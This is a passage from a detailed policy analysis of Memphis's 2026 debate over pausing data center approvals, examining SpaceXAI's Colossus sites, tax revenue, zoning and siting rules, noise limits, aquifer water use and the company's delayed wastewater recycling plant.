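The claim about Memphis's assets is partly true. The vacant Electrolux factory let SpaceXAI start quickly. But Colossus 2 was still running without utility power in May 2026, which suggests that Memphis had room for the second site before it could supply the electricity.

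The Chamber's explanation of why other places refuse data centers is too convenient, because some may lack capacity but others don't want them. Word In Black (2026) attributed the spread of moratoriums to worries about electricity and water demand, the environment and utility bills. Smart City Memphis, a local blog, wrote in August that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, for much the same reasons. The argument about bargaining power still mostly holds, since a refusal for any reason leaves companies with fewer options. But Memphis looks less special, because many of its own residents had the same objections.

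The weakest part of the case against a pause is the claim that it gives away the city's bargaining power. A city benefits from that power only if it asks for something, and Memphis had few chances to ask. SpaceXAI built by right on industrial land and took no tax incentives, so it needed little from the council. Council member Philip Spinosa, whose rival framework would have let construction continue, said on September 1, "We have not exercised our leverage to benefit the entire community," according to Word In Black. His admission is more telling because he agreed with the Chamber that Memphis should stay open to data centers.

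Supporters of the pause argued that if companies badly want what Memphis has, the city can set its terms first. Jana Swearengen-Washington, the council chair, made roughly this case on August 18. On the same day, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group, called for an 18-month moratorium in Tennessee and four other southeastern states so that they could "proactively set the terms of the buildout." A company would find it harder to play neighboring states against one another if they all paused together. But the group's list did not include Mississippi, where SpaceXAI was already expanding.

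The Chamber's argument is also inconsistent, because Memphis doesn't have much bargaining power to lose if companies can easily build elsewhere. A pause may drive companies away in that case, but if few other places can handle a large data center, they have good reason to wait a year for Memphis, and the city keeps its bargaining power during the pause.

The Chamber could answer that Memphis's main advantage is speed, which is why Musk wanted a vacant factory. For a company in such a hurry, a year's wait could outweigh the city's other advantages. Other places might also add power plants and transmission lines in the meantime, leaving Memphis in a weaker position in 2027 than in 2026. This argument is better than the one the Chamber published, and there is some support for it in Southaven, where SpaceXAI got another building approved while Memphis was debating the pause.

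Still, fast permitting gives the city bargaining power only if the city is sometimes willing to withhold it. A company that always gets its permits quickly has no reason to offer anything in return. The Chamber was right that a year-long pause could lose Memphis some projects, but "surrenders" is the wrong word for a temporary stop meant to give the city time to write terms. The Chamber's argument is a stronger objection to the length of the pause than to pausing at all.

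### Kelly Lomax's objection

On August 24, logistics executive Kelly Lomax wrote that a moratorium "stops new construction jobs and increases in the tax base" while leaving existing plants in operation. On this view, the city would give up growth without bringing the neighbors any relief.

The pause would not have reduced the jobs and tax revenue Memphis already had, because existing plants would have kept running. Minihard's construction jobs and future taxes were also fairly safe, since the pause probably would not have stopped it.

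The projects at risk were those without permits yet. The Chamber does not appear to have named any in its August statement. Some probably existed, since Smart City Memphis wrote that Memphis already had 13 data centers and that speculators were holding land for more.

If a data center were built across the state line in Southaven, electricians who live in Memphis could still drive there to work, but Memphis could not tax the building. Minihard was expected to be finished about half a year before a one-year pause could have ended, so Memphis might have had no large data center under construction for that time. Projects in Southaven could have replaced much of the work that builders lost, but not the tax revenue that the city lost.

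### What SpaceXAI, the mayor and the unions said

SpaceXAI appears to have taken no public position on the pause in August or October 2026. It may have seen little need to, since the Chamber was arguing against the ordinance and the company's newest building was unlikely to be affected. By mid-August the company had again said it would restart work on its stalled water recycling plant, according to a headline that accompanied Hardiman's report on the proposed moratorium.

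In June 2025, when the NAACP and an environmental group announced plans to sue over the company's turbines, the company said it was investing billions of dollars, paying millions in local taxes and creating hundreds of jobs (Sainz, 2025, *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*). The claims reflect what the company thought it was giving Memphis, but it made them more than a year before the council took up a pause.

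Mayor Paul Young published a newspaper column, *Data center investment requires new rules for growth*, on August 13, 2026, around the time the moratorium first appeared on a council agenda. He wrote that successful communities would support major investment "while maintaining the trust of the people who call them home" (Young, 2026). The headline favors new rules, as did the moratorium's sponsors and some of their opponents. Young does not seem to have said publicly in August whether he supported stopping approvals for a year while the city wrote the rules.

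In October, after the council rejected the long moratorium and chose a 135-day halt, Young defended that decision, according to *Paul Young defiende pausa de 135 días para nuevas solicitudes* (Cardozo, October 22, 2026). He was supporting a much shorter pause that the council had already passed, so his defense is poor evidence of what he thought about the August proposal.

Memphis's building trades unions, which represent workers such as electricians and pipefitters, also appear to have said nothing publicly about the ordinance. Their national organizations strongly favor data centers. Fortune (2026) reported on May 2 that the building trades had become allies of the tech companies, helping them counter local opposition and hostile legislation. North America's Building Trades Unions, which represents more than 3 million workers in the US and Canada, was among the industry's most vocal champions,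 according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*.

Other unions disagreed. About half a dozen leaders of unions in the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, stood with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 when he called for a national moratorium on data center construction. The split makes sense because construction unions get the building work, while other workers worry that AI will replace them. Memphis tradespeople probably leaned toward the national building trades' view, but that alone doesn't show that they opposed the pause.

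### How many permanent jobs

No count of permanent jobs at SpaceXAI's Memphis sites appears to be public. When the company cited "hundreds of jobs" in June 2025, it did not separate operating staff from construction workers. A data center can need a large construction crew for a year or two and a fairly small staff afterward.

Smart City Memphis complained in August 2026 that Young praised the economic opportunity in data centers without giving "actual job and salary numbers." The complaint was fair, and it also applies to the Chamber, because the company and its supporters had had two years since the first site opened to publish a number. Lomax's claim is easier to accept because it concerned construction jobs, which a stop on new permits would clearly affect.

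Because there is no count of the permanent jobs, they can't add much to the argument against the pause, which has to rely mainly on construction work and taxes.

### How much tax the city collects

The Community Benefits Ordinance makes it possible to estimate the taxes. According to Sainz, it requires Memphis to spend 25 percent of the company's city property tax on neighborhoods within five miles of the facility. Young proposed the ordinance while defending the company in an interview with WREG, and by June 13, 2025, he was calling it law in his newsletter.

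In August 2026 the council was preparing to spend nearly $3.3 million from the Paul R. Lowry Road property, the site of Colossus 1. If that was the neighborhoods' quarter, the city's total was four times as much:

$3.3 million ÷ 0.25 = $13.2 million

The $3.3 million is almost certainly the quarter of the tax bill set aside for the area near the site, because the plan was to spend all of it there. That would have left Memphis about $9.9 million for the rest of its budget. West Kentucky Star describes the $3.3 million as money "collected" in fiscal year 2026, which could also mean the whole tax bill.

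Smart City Memphis gave a much higher figure in August, writing that the company had produced "more than $25 million in new taxes." The blog didn't cite a source or say what period the figure covered. If all of it had been one year's city property tax under the ordinance, the neighborhoods should have received at least $6.25 million, nearly twice what the council was dividing up.

Both figures could be right. Two years of city tax at the Colossus 1 rate would come to $26.4 million. One year of city tax plus an equal county bill would give the same total, since Shelby County levies its own property tax, which the city's ordinance does not cover. The higher figure might also include Colossus 2, which stands on a separate property. The blog was discussing the city's budget, so a second year or a second site is somewhat more likely than county tax. Until the city publishes a breakdown, $13.2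 million is the safer figure for Colossus 1 because it comes from the council's spending plan.

Earlier estimates were higher still. In an undated interview with The Daily Memphian, Young asked whether Memphis was better off without the project or "with an additional $32 million" for education, infrastructure and housing. His mention of education suggests he was including county money, because the county pays most of the local share of school costs. In April 2025, the company forecast in a statement that tax revenue from the data center would probably exceed $100 million by 2026. The city's $13.2 million is about an eighth of that. The forecast may have combined several governments or several years, but if it was for annual revenue to Memphis, it was far too high.

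Based on these figures, if the pause had delayed a company that was ready to build another Colossus 1 by 12 months, Memphis would have gone without roughly $13.2 million, including $3.3 million for nearby neighborhoods. If the company had moved to Southaven instead, Memphis would have lost money every year, although the amount would probably have shrunk as the chips lost value. These sums are substantial for Memphis but small next to the billions that SpaceXAI said it was investing, so a company of that size could probably have afforded stricter terms from the city.

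### Where the $3.3 million was to go

Memphis Flyer listed five of the planned uses, totaling $2.32 million, on August 17, the day before the council was due to vote on them. West Kentucky Star counted nine projects in all, so the remaining $980,000 or so was probably for the other four.

| Planned use | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Home repairs | $1,400,000 | 42% |
| Neighborhood cleanup | $500,000 | 15% |
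| Blight remediation | $300,000 | 9% |
| Environmental monitoring, including air quality | $100,000 | 3% |
| Window air conditioners, box fans, filters and air purifiers | $20,000 | Under 1% |
| Other projects | About $980,000 | 30% |

Most of the listed money was for housing and the condition of the streets. These are real needs in South Memphis, and the cleanup money would pay workers, so the plan might have created a few local jobs. But air pollution was among residents' main complaints about the site, and monitoring and the cooling and filtering equipment together came to only $120,000, less than 4 percent of the total. At $200 each, 100 window air conditioners would use up the $20,000 for equipment and leave nothing for fans, filters or purifiers.

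It is also unclear how quickly anyone received the money. West Kentucky Star still described the plan as proposed on October 22, two months after the scheduled vote.

### Benefit agreements, training and hiring

The 25 percent share comes from a city law about how to spend taxes that SpaceXAI would owe anyway, so it costs the company nothing extra. West Kentucky Star describes it instead as an agreement between the company and the city. In August Swearengen-Washington wanted the companies themselves to contribute through benefit arrangements, training and hiring commitments, though she does not seem to have set numbers or deadlines for any of these.

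A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises things such as local hiring or money for parks, usually in exchange for public support or an approval it needs. Memphis had trouble finding something to offer in return.

Many cities tie tax breaks to a number of jobs and take them back if the company falls short. Memphis had given SpaceXAI no tax break, so it had none to take back. It could offer one to the next company, but that looks like a bad trade, because the city would give up part of a tax bill like Colossus 1's for what may be a small number of permanent jobs.

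The city could also attach hiring terms to sales of its land. SpaceXAI needed city land for its water recycling plant, and a buyer in that position might accept such terms. But this option exists only when a company needs city-owned land, and SpaceXAI did not need any for Minihard.

The council could also set aside part of the Community Benefits Ordinance money for training. Ten percent of the 2026 share would be about $330,000 a year, and the city would not need the company's consent. This would be the easiest of these options to carry out, but SpaceXAI would have no obligation to hire anyone who completed the training.

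A hiring commitment would need to be quite specific to be useful. It should count permanent employees separately from construction workers, specify whether contractors qualify, set a minimum wage and define who is a local resident. It would also need a penalty for noncompliance. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many people already work at the sites, so an annual employment report would be a sensible first requirement, and much easier to get than a promise to hire.

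Few people objected to the general idea of community benefits. Protect Our Aquifer included them in the minimum standards it proposed on August 18, and Spinosa put local economic participation and permanent jobs in his September framework, Memphis Flyer reported. Even the Chamber said it was committed to ensuring that any additional data centers invested sustainably in the community, but as a private association it could not force a company to do so.

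Construction training may be the most practical place to start. Fortune reported in May that the building trades were rushing to recruit apprentices for data center projects, so Memphis residents who trained for that work would have had a good chance of finding jobs in the city or across the state line.

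## Rules on where data centers may be built

A city can use zoning to decide which buildings may go on which land. As of July 2026, Memphis had no zoning rules for data centers, according to Tri-State Defender, a local newspaper. Council members began discussing such rules in committee on July 7, six weeks before the first vote on the pause.

### From the zoning district to the building permit

A project in Memphis can go through four steps under the Unified Development Code:

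1. Planners look up the land's zoning district. The code has three industrial districts, called Employment, Warehouse and Distribution, and Heavy Industrial.
2. They find the proposed use in a table, which shows whether that district allows it by right, allows it only with a special use permit, or forbids it.
3. Staff review the site plan, if the project needs one.
4. Staff issue the building permit.

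The development code that Memphis and Shelby County (2010) adopted has a table of land uses that lists tattoo parlors, wineries and asbestos products, but not data centers. The city and county have since amended the code, but it evidently still had no rules for data centers in 2026. Planners therefore have to classify a data center as another use, such as a warehouse or light industry.

Colossus 1, in the former Electrolux factory, is an example of how little review a data center can need. The land was already industrial, so SpaceXAI didn't need to have it rezoned. (Press accounts don't say which of the three districts it is in.) Planners accepted the data center as a use the district allowed by right, so only staff reviews remained. *Musk ‘Supercomputer’ Raises Water, Power, and Pollution Concerns in Memphis* (Hammon, 2024) reports that the company finished the project in 122 days, before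 it had all its environmental permits.

If the code had required a special use permit, the company would have had to get through a public hearing at the second step. The difference is clear from the hearing and notice rules in Memphis and Shelby County's *Unified Development Code*:

| | Site plan for a by-right use | Special use permit |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Only if someone appeals, before the Board of Adjustment | Always, before the Land Use Control Board |
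| City Council hearing | None | Only if someone appeals |
| Sign on the property | No | Yes, 10 to 30 days before the hearing |
| Letters to neighboring owners | Only if someone appeals | Yes, to owners within at least 500 feet |

The council would therefore have had a say before SpaceXAI could get its building permit, but only if someone had appealed the board's decision. To guarantee itself a vote on every large data center, the council would also need to change the procedure.

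Even without an appeal, the hearing would have given the council advance notice. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Yolanda Cooper-Sutton learned about the first data center from the evening news on June 5, 2024. If the satellite dates are right, construction had begun six weeks earlier.

The letters might not have reached many residents. They go to property owners, so renters would not get one, and the owners closest to a factory in an industrial park may be other businesses. Neighborhood associations are a better way to reach residents, because the code also requires notice to any registered association with property within 1,500 feet.

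Memphis spared developers the old code's hearings because they were "one more hurdle" for a developer choosing between two locations, according to Josh Whitehead, then the planning director, in Smart Growth America's *Changing development codes to promote smart growth in Memphis*. *Memphis Unified Development Code*, a summary on the website Community-Wealth.org, gives another reason, describing the old process as corrupt and politicized and the new one as a system in which politicians set policy by adopting a map.

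Both are good reasons not to send every project to the council. They apply less to a handful of very large data centers, since a few extra hearings a year would not bring back the old system.

### Rhonda Logan's argument

On October 20, 2026, the night the council rejected the long pause, Rhonda Logan told her colleagues, "The only thing that we can do is land use." She said Musk could come to Memphis only because of the zoning, West Kentucky Star reported.

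Logan was mostly right. Other bodies decide on air permits and power generation. The council also votes on land sales and on how to spend data center taxes, but neither vote would have let it stop a company from opening a data center in a factory the company already controlled. Land use was the council's main power over a project like Colossus 1.

The code's stated purposes include minimizing air and water pollution and protecting the water table, so rules on where data centers may be built can take both into account. A landowner can't apply to change the code's text, but the council can start that process itself. The change then needs public hearings before the Land Use Control Board and the governing bodies.

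ProPublica reported that residents of Maricopa County, Arizona, and Prince William County, Virginia, had used zoning to keep data centers out. Memphis residents could not do the same because the xAI building was already on industrial land. Before xAI arrived, however, the council and the county could have changed what industrial zoning allowed. Logan's account of how Musk got into Memphis therefore also supports changing the code.

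Such a change would come too late for Minihard. Under the 2010 text, a building permit issued before an amendment stays in effect if work starts within six months, and clearing and grading count as work. Work at Minihard was well under way by August.

### Distance and noise

In August, JB Smiley Jr. complained about the lack of rules on distance and noise. That month, Word In Black reported that the new rules would cover noise and buffer zones around residential areas.

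No one seems to have proposed a minimum distance in feet or a noise limit in decibels. Press accounts of Protect Our Aquifer's minimum standards, and of the frameworks that Philip Spinosa and Jeff Warren presented on September 1, give neither. The omission is understandable in August, since the year-long pause was meant for working out such details. It is a bigger weakness in the frameworks, which their backers offered as a middle ground. For example, residents can't tell from "community and resident protection," one of Spinosa's five headings, whether a data center could be built 200 feet from their homes or would have to be half a mile away.

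Other places have been more specific:

- A document from Rush County (2026), in Indiana, limits noise at the property line to 60 decibels by day and 45 at night. It also requires smaller data centers to stand at least 200 feet from adjoining residential land, and it restricts tests of backup generators to weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.
- Lexington, Kentucky, drafted a 1,000-foot buffer between data centers and farmland outside its urban area, according to lexingtonky.news' *Lexington pauses data center approvals amid zoning review*. The draft would also ban any data center larger than 50,000 square feet. Minihard is about six times that size.

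Lexington wrote its buffer largely to protect horse farms, so Memphis could not simply copy it. But a buffer at least as wide seems reasonable for homes in Boxtown.

Distance and noise limits depend on each other. In open air, the sound from a single small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles:

drop in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(new distance ÷ old distance)

If a cooling unit measures 60 decibels at 200 feet, its noise would fall to Rush County's nighttime limit of 45 decibels at about 1,100 feet. A 200-foot setback might therefore do little for people trying to sleep, unless the company also installed quieter equipment or walls. The distance needed could be longer for a long row of fans, because its noise fades more slowly close to the building.

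Rush County sets its noise limit in A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sound. A data center could meet that limit and still produce a hum that keeps neighbors awake, so Memphis would benefit from a separate limit for low frequencies.

A distance rule would help only the neighbors of future data centers. A general noise ordinance could probably cover existing ones too, because a city can limit the noise a business makes without taking away its right to be there. Such an ordinance would be another exception to Logan's claim, and it would help people living near Colossus 1 more than a distance rule would.

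### A data center category

The code needs an entry for data centers before planners can apply any of these rules, and it is difficult to decide which ones to include. Brett Ragsdale, who directs the city and county planning division, said in July that smaller data centers throughout Memphis support institutions such as St. Jude children's hospital. Antonio Adams, the city's chief operating officer, did not want the rules to suggest that all data centers were harmful, since hospitals depend on them to save lives. Tri-State Defender reported that council members and city leaders wanted to limit the effect on small operations.

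The August ordinance's definition of a data center had no minimum size, so it would be a poor model for permanent rules in the code. It could require a hospital to go through hearings for a server building that were meant for projects like Colossus 2.

The simplest solution is to divide data centers into at least two size categories. Small ones could remain a by-right use, while large ones would need a special use permit and would be subject to the distance and noise limits. Rush County caps its lowest tier at 50,000 square feet and 5 megawatts. For Memphis, electrical capacity is the better measure, because a company can add chips without adding floor area. Even a threshold of 50 megawatts would easily cover a data center on the scale of Colossus 1.

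By October, Mayor Paul Young had ordered a 90-day study of rules for large-scale and "hyperscale" data centers, Cardozo reported. The study's scope suggests that the city administration, too, was no longer targeting small ones.

### Nashville's rules near sensitive sites

Nashville council member Mike Cortese explained in a message to constituents that his city's zoning code also had no specific definition of a data center. Without one, the city would have to review projects under categories not designed for them. He described a pause on permits until November 1, 2026, or until new rules took effect. By late October, the end date had changed to December 1.

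After the company DC BLOX proposed a data center near the Nashville Zoo, Nashville's council passed laws during the pause against data centers near sensitive places such as zoos, Memphis Flyer reported on August 17. The council also moved to acquire the land by eminent domain, which lets a government take private property for public use if it pays the owner. DC BLOX sued. A federal judge dismissed the suit, but the company planned to file an amended complaint.

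The siting law is the part Memphis could most easily adopt. A list of protected places is easy to understand and would address Smiley's complaint about schools. Memphis could list schools, day cares, hospitals and nursing homes and set one minimum distance between data centers and any of them. It should also list homes, because otherwise a neighborhood with none of these places would get no protection.

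Eminent domain would be much harder to copy. It makes the most sense before a company has built anything, and it can be very expensive. SpaceX's affiliate paid $185 million for the Colossus 1 building, about 14 times what the city appears to collect from that site in a year.

### Black neighborhoods

When Spinosa and Warren presented their frameworks on September 1, Cooper-Sutton objected that the proposed rules did nothing about data centers being placed in Black communities, Memphis Flyer reported. All three of SpaceXAI's data centers in the city were in or near mostly Black neighborhoods. Colossus 1 is near Boxtown, and Colossus 2 and Minihard are in Whitehaven.

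The objection would stand even if the company chose these sites only because they had large vacant buildings on industrial land, since that land was next to Black neighborhoods long before the company arrived. Amanda Garcia, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, said in 2024 that AI was imposing "the same kinds of pollution burdens" that industry had imposed for a century, according to Michigan Public.

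The code reserves the Heavy Industrial district for uses that "by their nature create some nuisance" and don't belong near homes. The Employment district is for businesses that run in a "relatively clean and quiet manner." These are only statements of intent, and they don't help families who already live beside the industrial park.

An ordinary siting rule could even make things worse. If Memphis required every data center to go on industrial land, it would send the next ones to the neighborhoods that already have the most industry. A rule that answered Cooper-Sutton would probably need these parts:

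- **A count of what is already there.** Before approving a large data center, the city would add up the existing data centers, turbines and other major polluters within a set distance, and refuse the project if the total was too high.
- **A minimum distance between data centers.** This would have stopped Minihard, which is next door to Colossus 2, if the rule had existed in time. It would not have separated Colossus 2 from Colossus 1, which is several miles away.
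- **Coverage of expansions.** SpaceXAI already has its campuses, so a rule for new sites alone would miss much of the likely growth.

The rule should be based on pollution, noise and distance rather than residents' race, because courts are very skeptical of laws that classify people by race. It would still protect Boxtown if the city chose the criteria well.

The count is the most important part and the hardest to write, because the city would need good local data on pollution and would have to decide how much is too much. A spacing rule is simpler, but it could just move the next data center to another Black neighborhood a few miles away. Press accounts don't describe the contents of Cooper-Sutton's framework, so it is unclear whether she wanted anything like this.

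### The case for a joint ordinance

On September 1, Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer asked the council for a joint ordinance, saying, "Let's make this work for the county and city." She wanted officials to consider the rules as a whole, which she said would take time.

The Unified Development Code covers Memphis and unincorporated Shelby County, the land outside any city or town. There is a practical case for tightening the rules in both areas. If only Memphis tightened its rules, a company could look for a site just outside the city limits. The data center might still have Memphians as neighbors and could draw on the same aquifer, but the city would collect no property tax from it and have no say over the project.

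The County Commission approved the original code on August 9, 2010, and the council approved it the next day. But a joint rule can stall if either body objects, which is a serious drawback when a company can finish a data center in four months.

On October 12, county commissioners advanced a pause of up to a year for the unincorporated area, according to The Daily Memphian's *County Commission advances data center pause*. On October 20, the city council chose a halt that would last until March 5, 2027. If the county adopted the full year, the city's pause could end months earlier, and the council would have to extend it or finish the rules sooner than the commission needed to.

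Even a joint ordinance wouldn't cover Germantown, Collierville or the county's other incorporated suburbs, because the shared code doesn't apply there. Each of them would have to pass its own rules.

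## Rules on water and cooling

Memphis gets all its drinking water from the Memphis Sand Aquifer, a deep layer of water-bearing sand. SpaceXAI cools its Memphis data centers with the same water, which it buys from MLGW. In August 2026, supporters of the pause wanted rules on which water data centers could use. They based much of their case on the fact that the company had stopped building a water recycling plant it had promised.

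### How water cools a data center

Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In a large AI data center, pipes usually carry water or another coolant past the chips to pick up that heat, which then has to go outdoors.

An evaporative system removes heat by letting water evaporate, often in a cooling tower. Each gallon that evaporates carries away about 2.6 kilowatt-hours of heat, and the operator has to replace that water. A large data center can consume from several hundred thousand to more than a million gallons a day, mostly through evaporation, according to the law firm Baker Donelson.

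A closed-loop system keeps the same liquid in sealed pipes, and fans blow air across them to remove the heat. Oracle (2026) says each of the four buildings in a New Mexico project needs about 2.5 million gallons once, to fill the pipes, and then at most 1,000 gallons a year.

The term "closed-loop" can mislead, because a sealed loop inside the building can pass its heat to an evaporative tower outside, which consumes water. A rule meant to save water therefore has to cover the outdoor equipment too.

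If Colossus 1 had shed all its heat by evaporation at the 340 megawatts it had in July 2025, it would have needed about 3.1 million gallons a day:

340,000 kilowatts × 24 hours ÷ 2.6 ≈ 3.1 million gallons

The site's water bills show much less water use than that, so it probably gets rid of most of its heat without evaporating water, unless it was running far below capacity.

### How much SpaceXAI uses

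| Date | What the figure measures | Gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Supply MLGW agreed to provide to Colossus 1 | 1,300,000 |
| August 3 – September 4, 2025 | Colossus 1, highest use in the 2025 bills | About 381,000 |
| March 2026 | Colossus 1, average use | 812,502 |
| May 2026 | Maximum the company had requested for both Memphis campuses | 3,700,000 |

The first figure comes from Protect Our Aquifer's *xAI Supercomputer*, which also predicted that demand would pass 5 million gallons a day. *What a year's worth of xAI power bills tell us* (Hardiman, 2025) gives the 2025 peak and reports that Colossus 1 had never come close to the million gallons a day in early projections. That was true in December 2025, but within three months the site was using more than twice its 2025 peak. Memphis Flyer reported the March figure, which came from Protect Our Aquifer. The group expected summer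 use to be higher.

These amounts are small compared with the city's total use. *Democrat-Aligned NGOs Are Trying to 'Save' Memphis From Its Best Neighbor*, a newsletter article by amuse that favors the company, cites a Greater Memphis Chamber estimate that the recycling plant would cut industrial demand on the aquifer by about 9 percent. The plant's capacity is 13 million gallons a day. If that is 9 percent of demand, the total is about 144 million gallons a day, which is too much for industry alone but plausible for all of MLGW's pumping. On that rough estimate, Colossus 1 used about 0.6 percent of the city's water in March, and the full request for both campuses would be about 2.6 percent.

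In his August 2026 opinion article, quoted by Word In Black, Justin Pearson wrote that Colossus 1 needs "millions of gallons of fresh drinking water to cool," without saying over what period. The site used more than 25 million gallons in March, so the statement is correct for a month or a week. Many readers will assume he meant per day, which would require at least two and a half times the site's March use. The company did request millions of gallons a day, but for its two Memphis campuses combined.

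### Why the location of the wells matters

In *MLGW on why Memphis’ water future is secure*, published on September 1, 2026, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, argued that the city was not running out of water. He wrote that the system was "sustainably replenishing itself," partly because local demand had fallen, but that Memphis could not afford to be complacent. The percentages above support his argument.

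But critics were at least as worried about contamination. A thick layer of clay separates the aquifer from dirtier groundwater above it, but the clay has holes. Wittenberg and Willson (2026) report in *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* that a 2023 study by the University of Memphis and MLGW counted six known breaches and 36 suspected ones. Daniel Larsen, an earth scientist at the university, told them that heavier pumping near a breach raises the risk of drawing pollution down from the surface. Colossus 1 is in such an area. The shallow groundwater at TVA's old coal ash ponds nearby contains arsenic, and Protect Our Aquifer says there is also arsenic above MLGW's Davis Wellfield.

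So the site's share of the city's total pumping is the wrong number for judging this risk. Half a percent spread across every MLGW well would hardly matter, but the same water from a few wells near a breach could. Larsen said that he and other researchers lacked up-to-date independent data on groundwater around the coal plant and the data center. The danger is therefore plausible but unmeasured, which is a good reason for the city to require monitoring wells whatever else it decides. (TVA says its coal ash has not affected the aquifer.)

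### The promised recycling plant

People proposed cooling local industry with treated sewage before SpaceXAI came to Memphis. In 2016, TVA planned to drill its own wells close to the coal ash for a new gas plant. Residents founded Protect Our Aquifer to fight the plan, and in 2019 TVA agreed to use only MLGW's water. The group then campaigned for TVA to switch to recycled wastewater. MLGW had also been designing a wastewater recycling plant but had not found the money for it.

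When SpaceXAI arrived in 2024, local officials suggested that it build the plant. McGowen told Wittenberg and Willson that the company offered to do so "because we asked them to" and because it could raise the money faster than the city. The company also agreed to buy water from MLGW rather than drill a well.

The plant would clean up to 13 million gallons a day of treated wastewater for use in industrial cooling. A city sewage works now discharges this water into the Mississippi River. The maximum is 16 times what Colossus 1 used in March, so most of the benefit would depend on other customers, especially TVA. Colossus 2 is several miles away and would not be connected.

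In March 2025 the council voted 9–1, with one abstention or recusal, to sell the company the plant's 13-acre site for $820,000, Tri-State Defender reported. The company broke ground in October 2025 and expected to have recycled water by fall 2026.

Work on the plant stopped in April 2026. The project manager, Mark Carroll, said on April 8 that the pause had surprised even him, because the company had spent millions and had a warehouse full of custom equipment. Musk wrote the next day that the company would finish its second data center first and then build the plant. McGowen suggested that cost was a factor. He told a local television station that MLGW had estimated the cost at $200 million in its first conversation with the company, which had hoped to spend $80 million.

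The company could have afforded either sum. Anthropic had agreed to pay close to $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus 1, so $200 million was about five days' rent. But the plant would take a very long time to pay for itself through water savings alone. Protect Our Aquifer found that the company pays 19 cents per 100 gallons, against 32 cents for regular customers. At March's rate of use, its water costs about $560,000 a year, so a $200 million plant would take more than 350 years to recover its cost. Selling water to TVA and others could shorten that, but it isn't clear whether the company would earn anything from the sales. Its main reason to build was to keep the goodwill of Memphis, so the plant is easy to postpone when another project is urgent.

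Mayor Paul Young responded that "promises to this community are not optional" and raised the matter with company executives. On June 23 he announced that SpaceXAI's president, Michael Nicolls, had committed to resuming construction "no later than Q1 2027." McGowen told council members that day that the commitment was verbal and a written timeline would follow, the Memphis Flyer reported. He said the restart would take so long because the original engineers had left and the company needed a new team.

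In mid-August, SpaceXAI repeated on X its promise to restart work on the water plant and gave a timeline, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI once again said it will restart work on water plant*. It put the promise in a letter in September. On November 20, city officials confirmed that work would resume in January 2027, according to the newspaper's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*.

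### What the plant says about unwritten promises

City officials saw the plant as a negotiating success. They asked for it without a tax incentive to offer, and the company agreed to build something the city had failed to build for years. When work stopped, the mayor called the executives and got a new date.

Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer said in May that officials had not done enough to hold the company accountable. "So now they can just say 'never mind,'" she said. Environmentalists also faulted the city for not requiring the later data centers to use recycled water. In June, Houston asked for legally binding terms and a public hearing with the company, though the mayor had already declined to host a public meeting.

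The officials are right that asking worked, since otherwise there would probably have been no project to pause. But the critics have the stronger argument about what to do next. The company had no legal duty to build the plant, and the mayor's office said the city "cannot mandate construction." The promise also left unclear who would own the plant, which a written agreement would have settled. The Memphis Flyer reported that at a committee meeting in June, JB Smiley Jr. recalled hearing that the city would eventually take over the plant, while the city's chief legal officer, Tannera Gibson, said the plan had always been for the company to own and run it.

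The only written term that gave the city some power was in the land sale, which closed in mid-May 2026. If the company did not begin substantial construction within a year of the closing, the city could take the land back. Sources differ on how strong this term is. Wittenberg and Willson, writing before the closing, reported that the city could buy the land back only if construction had not begun, and it had already begun. Gibson told the council in June that the city could reclaim the land if the company didn't build the plant, but would have to negotiate over anything already on it. Taking back a half-built plant would not save any water.

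A restart in January would come about four months before the deadline in the land deal. The deadline may not have influenced the company's choice of date, but it gave Memphis a firmer commitment than a post on X.

### Protect Our Aquifer's standards

The minimum standards that Protect Our Aquifer proposed on August 18 would also define which water sources data centers may use. The group asked for a schedule and completion date for the plant. The January restart meets only part of that request, because work can restart on time and still take years to finish.

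The group did not publicly set a limit in gallons as part of its standards. A draft from Little Rock, Arkansas, shows what such standards could look like (City of Little Rock, 2026). It would bar data centers from using their own wells as the main source of cooling water. Applicants for large data centers would have to submit an engineer's report on where their water comes from and where it goes. The draft also proposes a limit of 0.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, with annual reports on actual use.

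The well ban would suit Memphis, since it would turn SpaceXAI's voluntary choice to buy water from MLGW into a rule for everyone. The efficiency limit would do less, because at 340 megawatts it would allow about 1.1 million gallons a day, more than Colossus 1 used in March, and the allowance would grow with every megawatt the company added. Memphis would also need a cap on total gallons, at least for wells near known breaches.

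The standards should also cover timing. SpaceXAI built the data center first and put off the plant, so by April 2026 the city had nothing left to withhold. A rule could forbid a large data center from opening, or from growing past a set size, until its recycled water is available. MLGW could perhaps put the same condition in its water contracts. Charging the company the regular price would be simpler but almost useless, because it would add only about $385,000 a year at March's rate of use.

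### Jeff Warren's ban

Council member Jeff Warren said in July that SpaceXAI was in Memphis partly because "they know we've got the aquifer." His September framework would ban data centers whose cooling relies on evaporating large amounts of water or on "large amounts of local water withdrawal," the Memphis Flyer reported.

The second half of the ban needs to define "withdrawal." If the term means pumping from a company's own wells, the ban would not affect a company like SpaceXAI, which buys its water from MLGW. If it includes water that MLGW pumps for a customer, the ban would cover data centers like SpaceXAI's, and "large" would need a number. The ban on evaporation is clearer, and other cities have considered similar rules. A Nashville bill would require closed-loop cooling, according to NewsChannel 5. A Texas commission was more precise, recommending "non-evaporative, closed-loop technology"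 and allowing some extra evaporative cooling only with water stored on site, according to City of Fort Worth's *Data Centers*. This wording is better for Memphis because "closed-loop" alone does not rule out evaporation.

Warren's ban on all large evaporative cooling systems could also leave the recycling plant with fewer future customers, because the plant is useful to data centers only if they evaporate water. Recycled wastewater puts no strain on the aquifer, so the ban should exempt data centers that cool with it.

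None of these rules had been settled by mid-November. The council had set aside its competing proposals while it worked on a more detailed draft, according to The Daily Memphian's *Proposed Memphis data center regulations start to show up in writing*.

### Saving water can take more electricity

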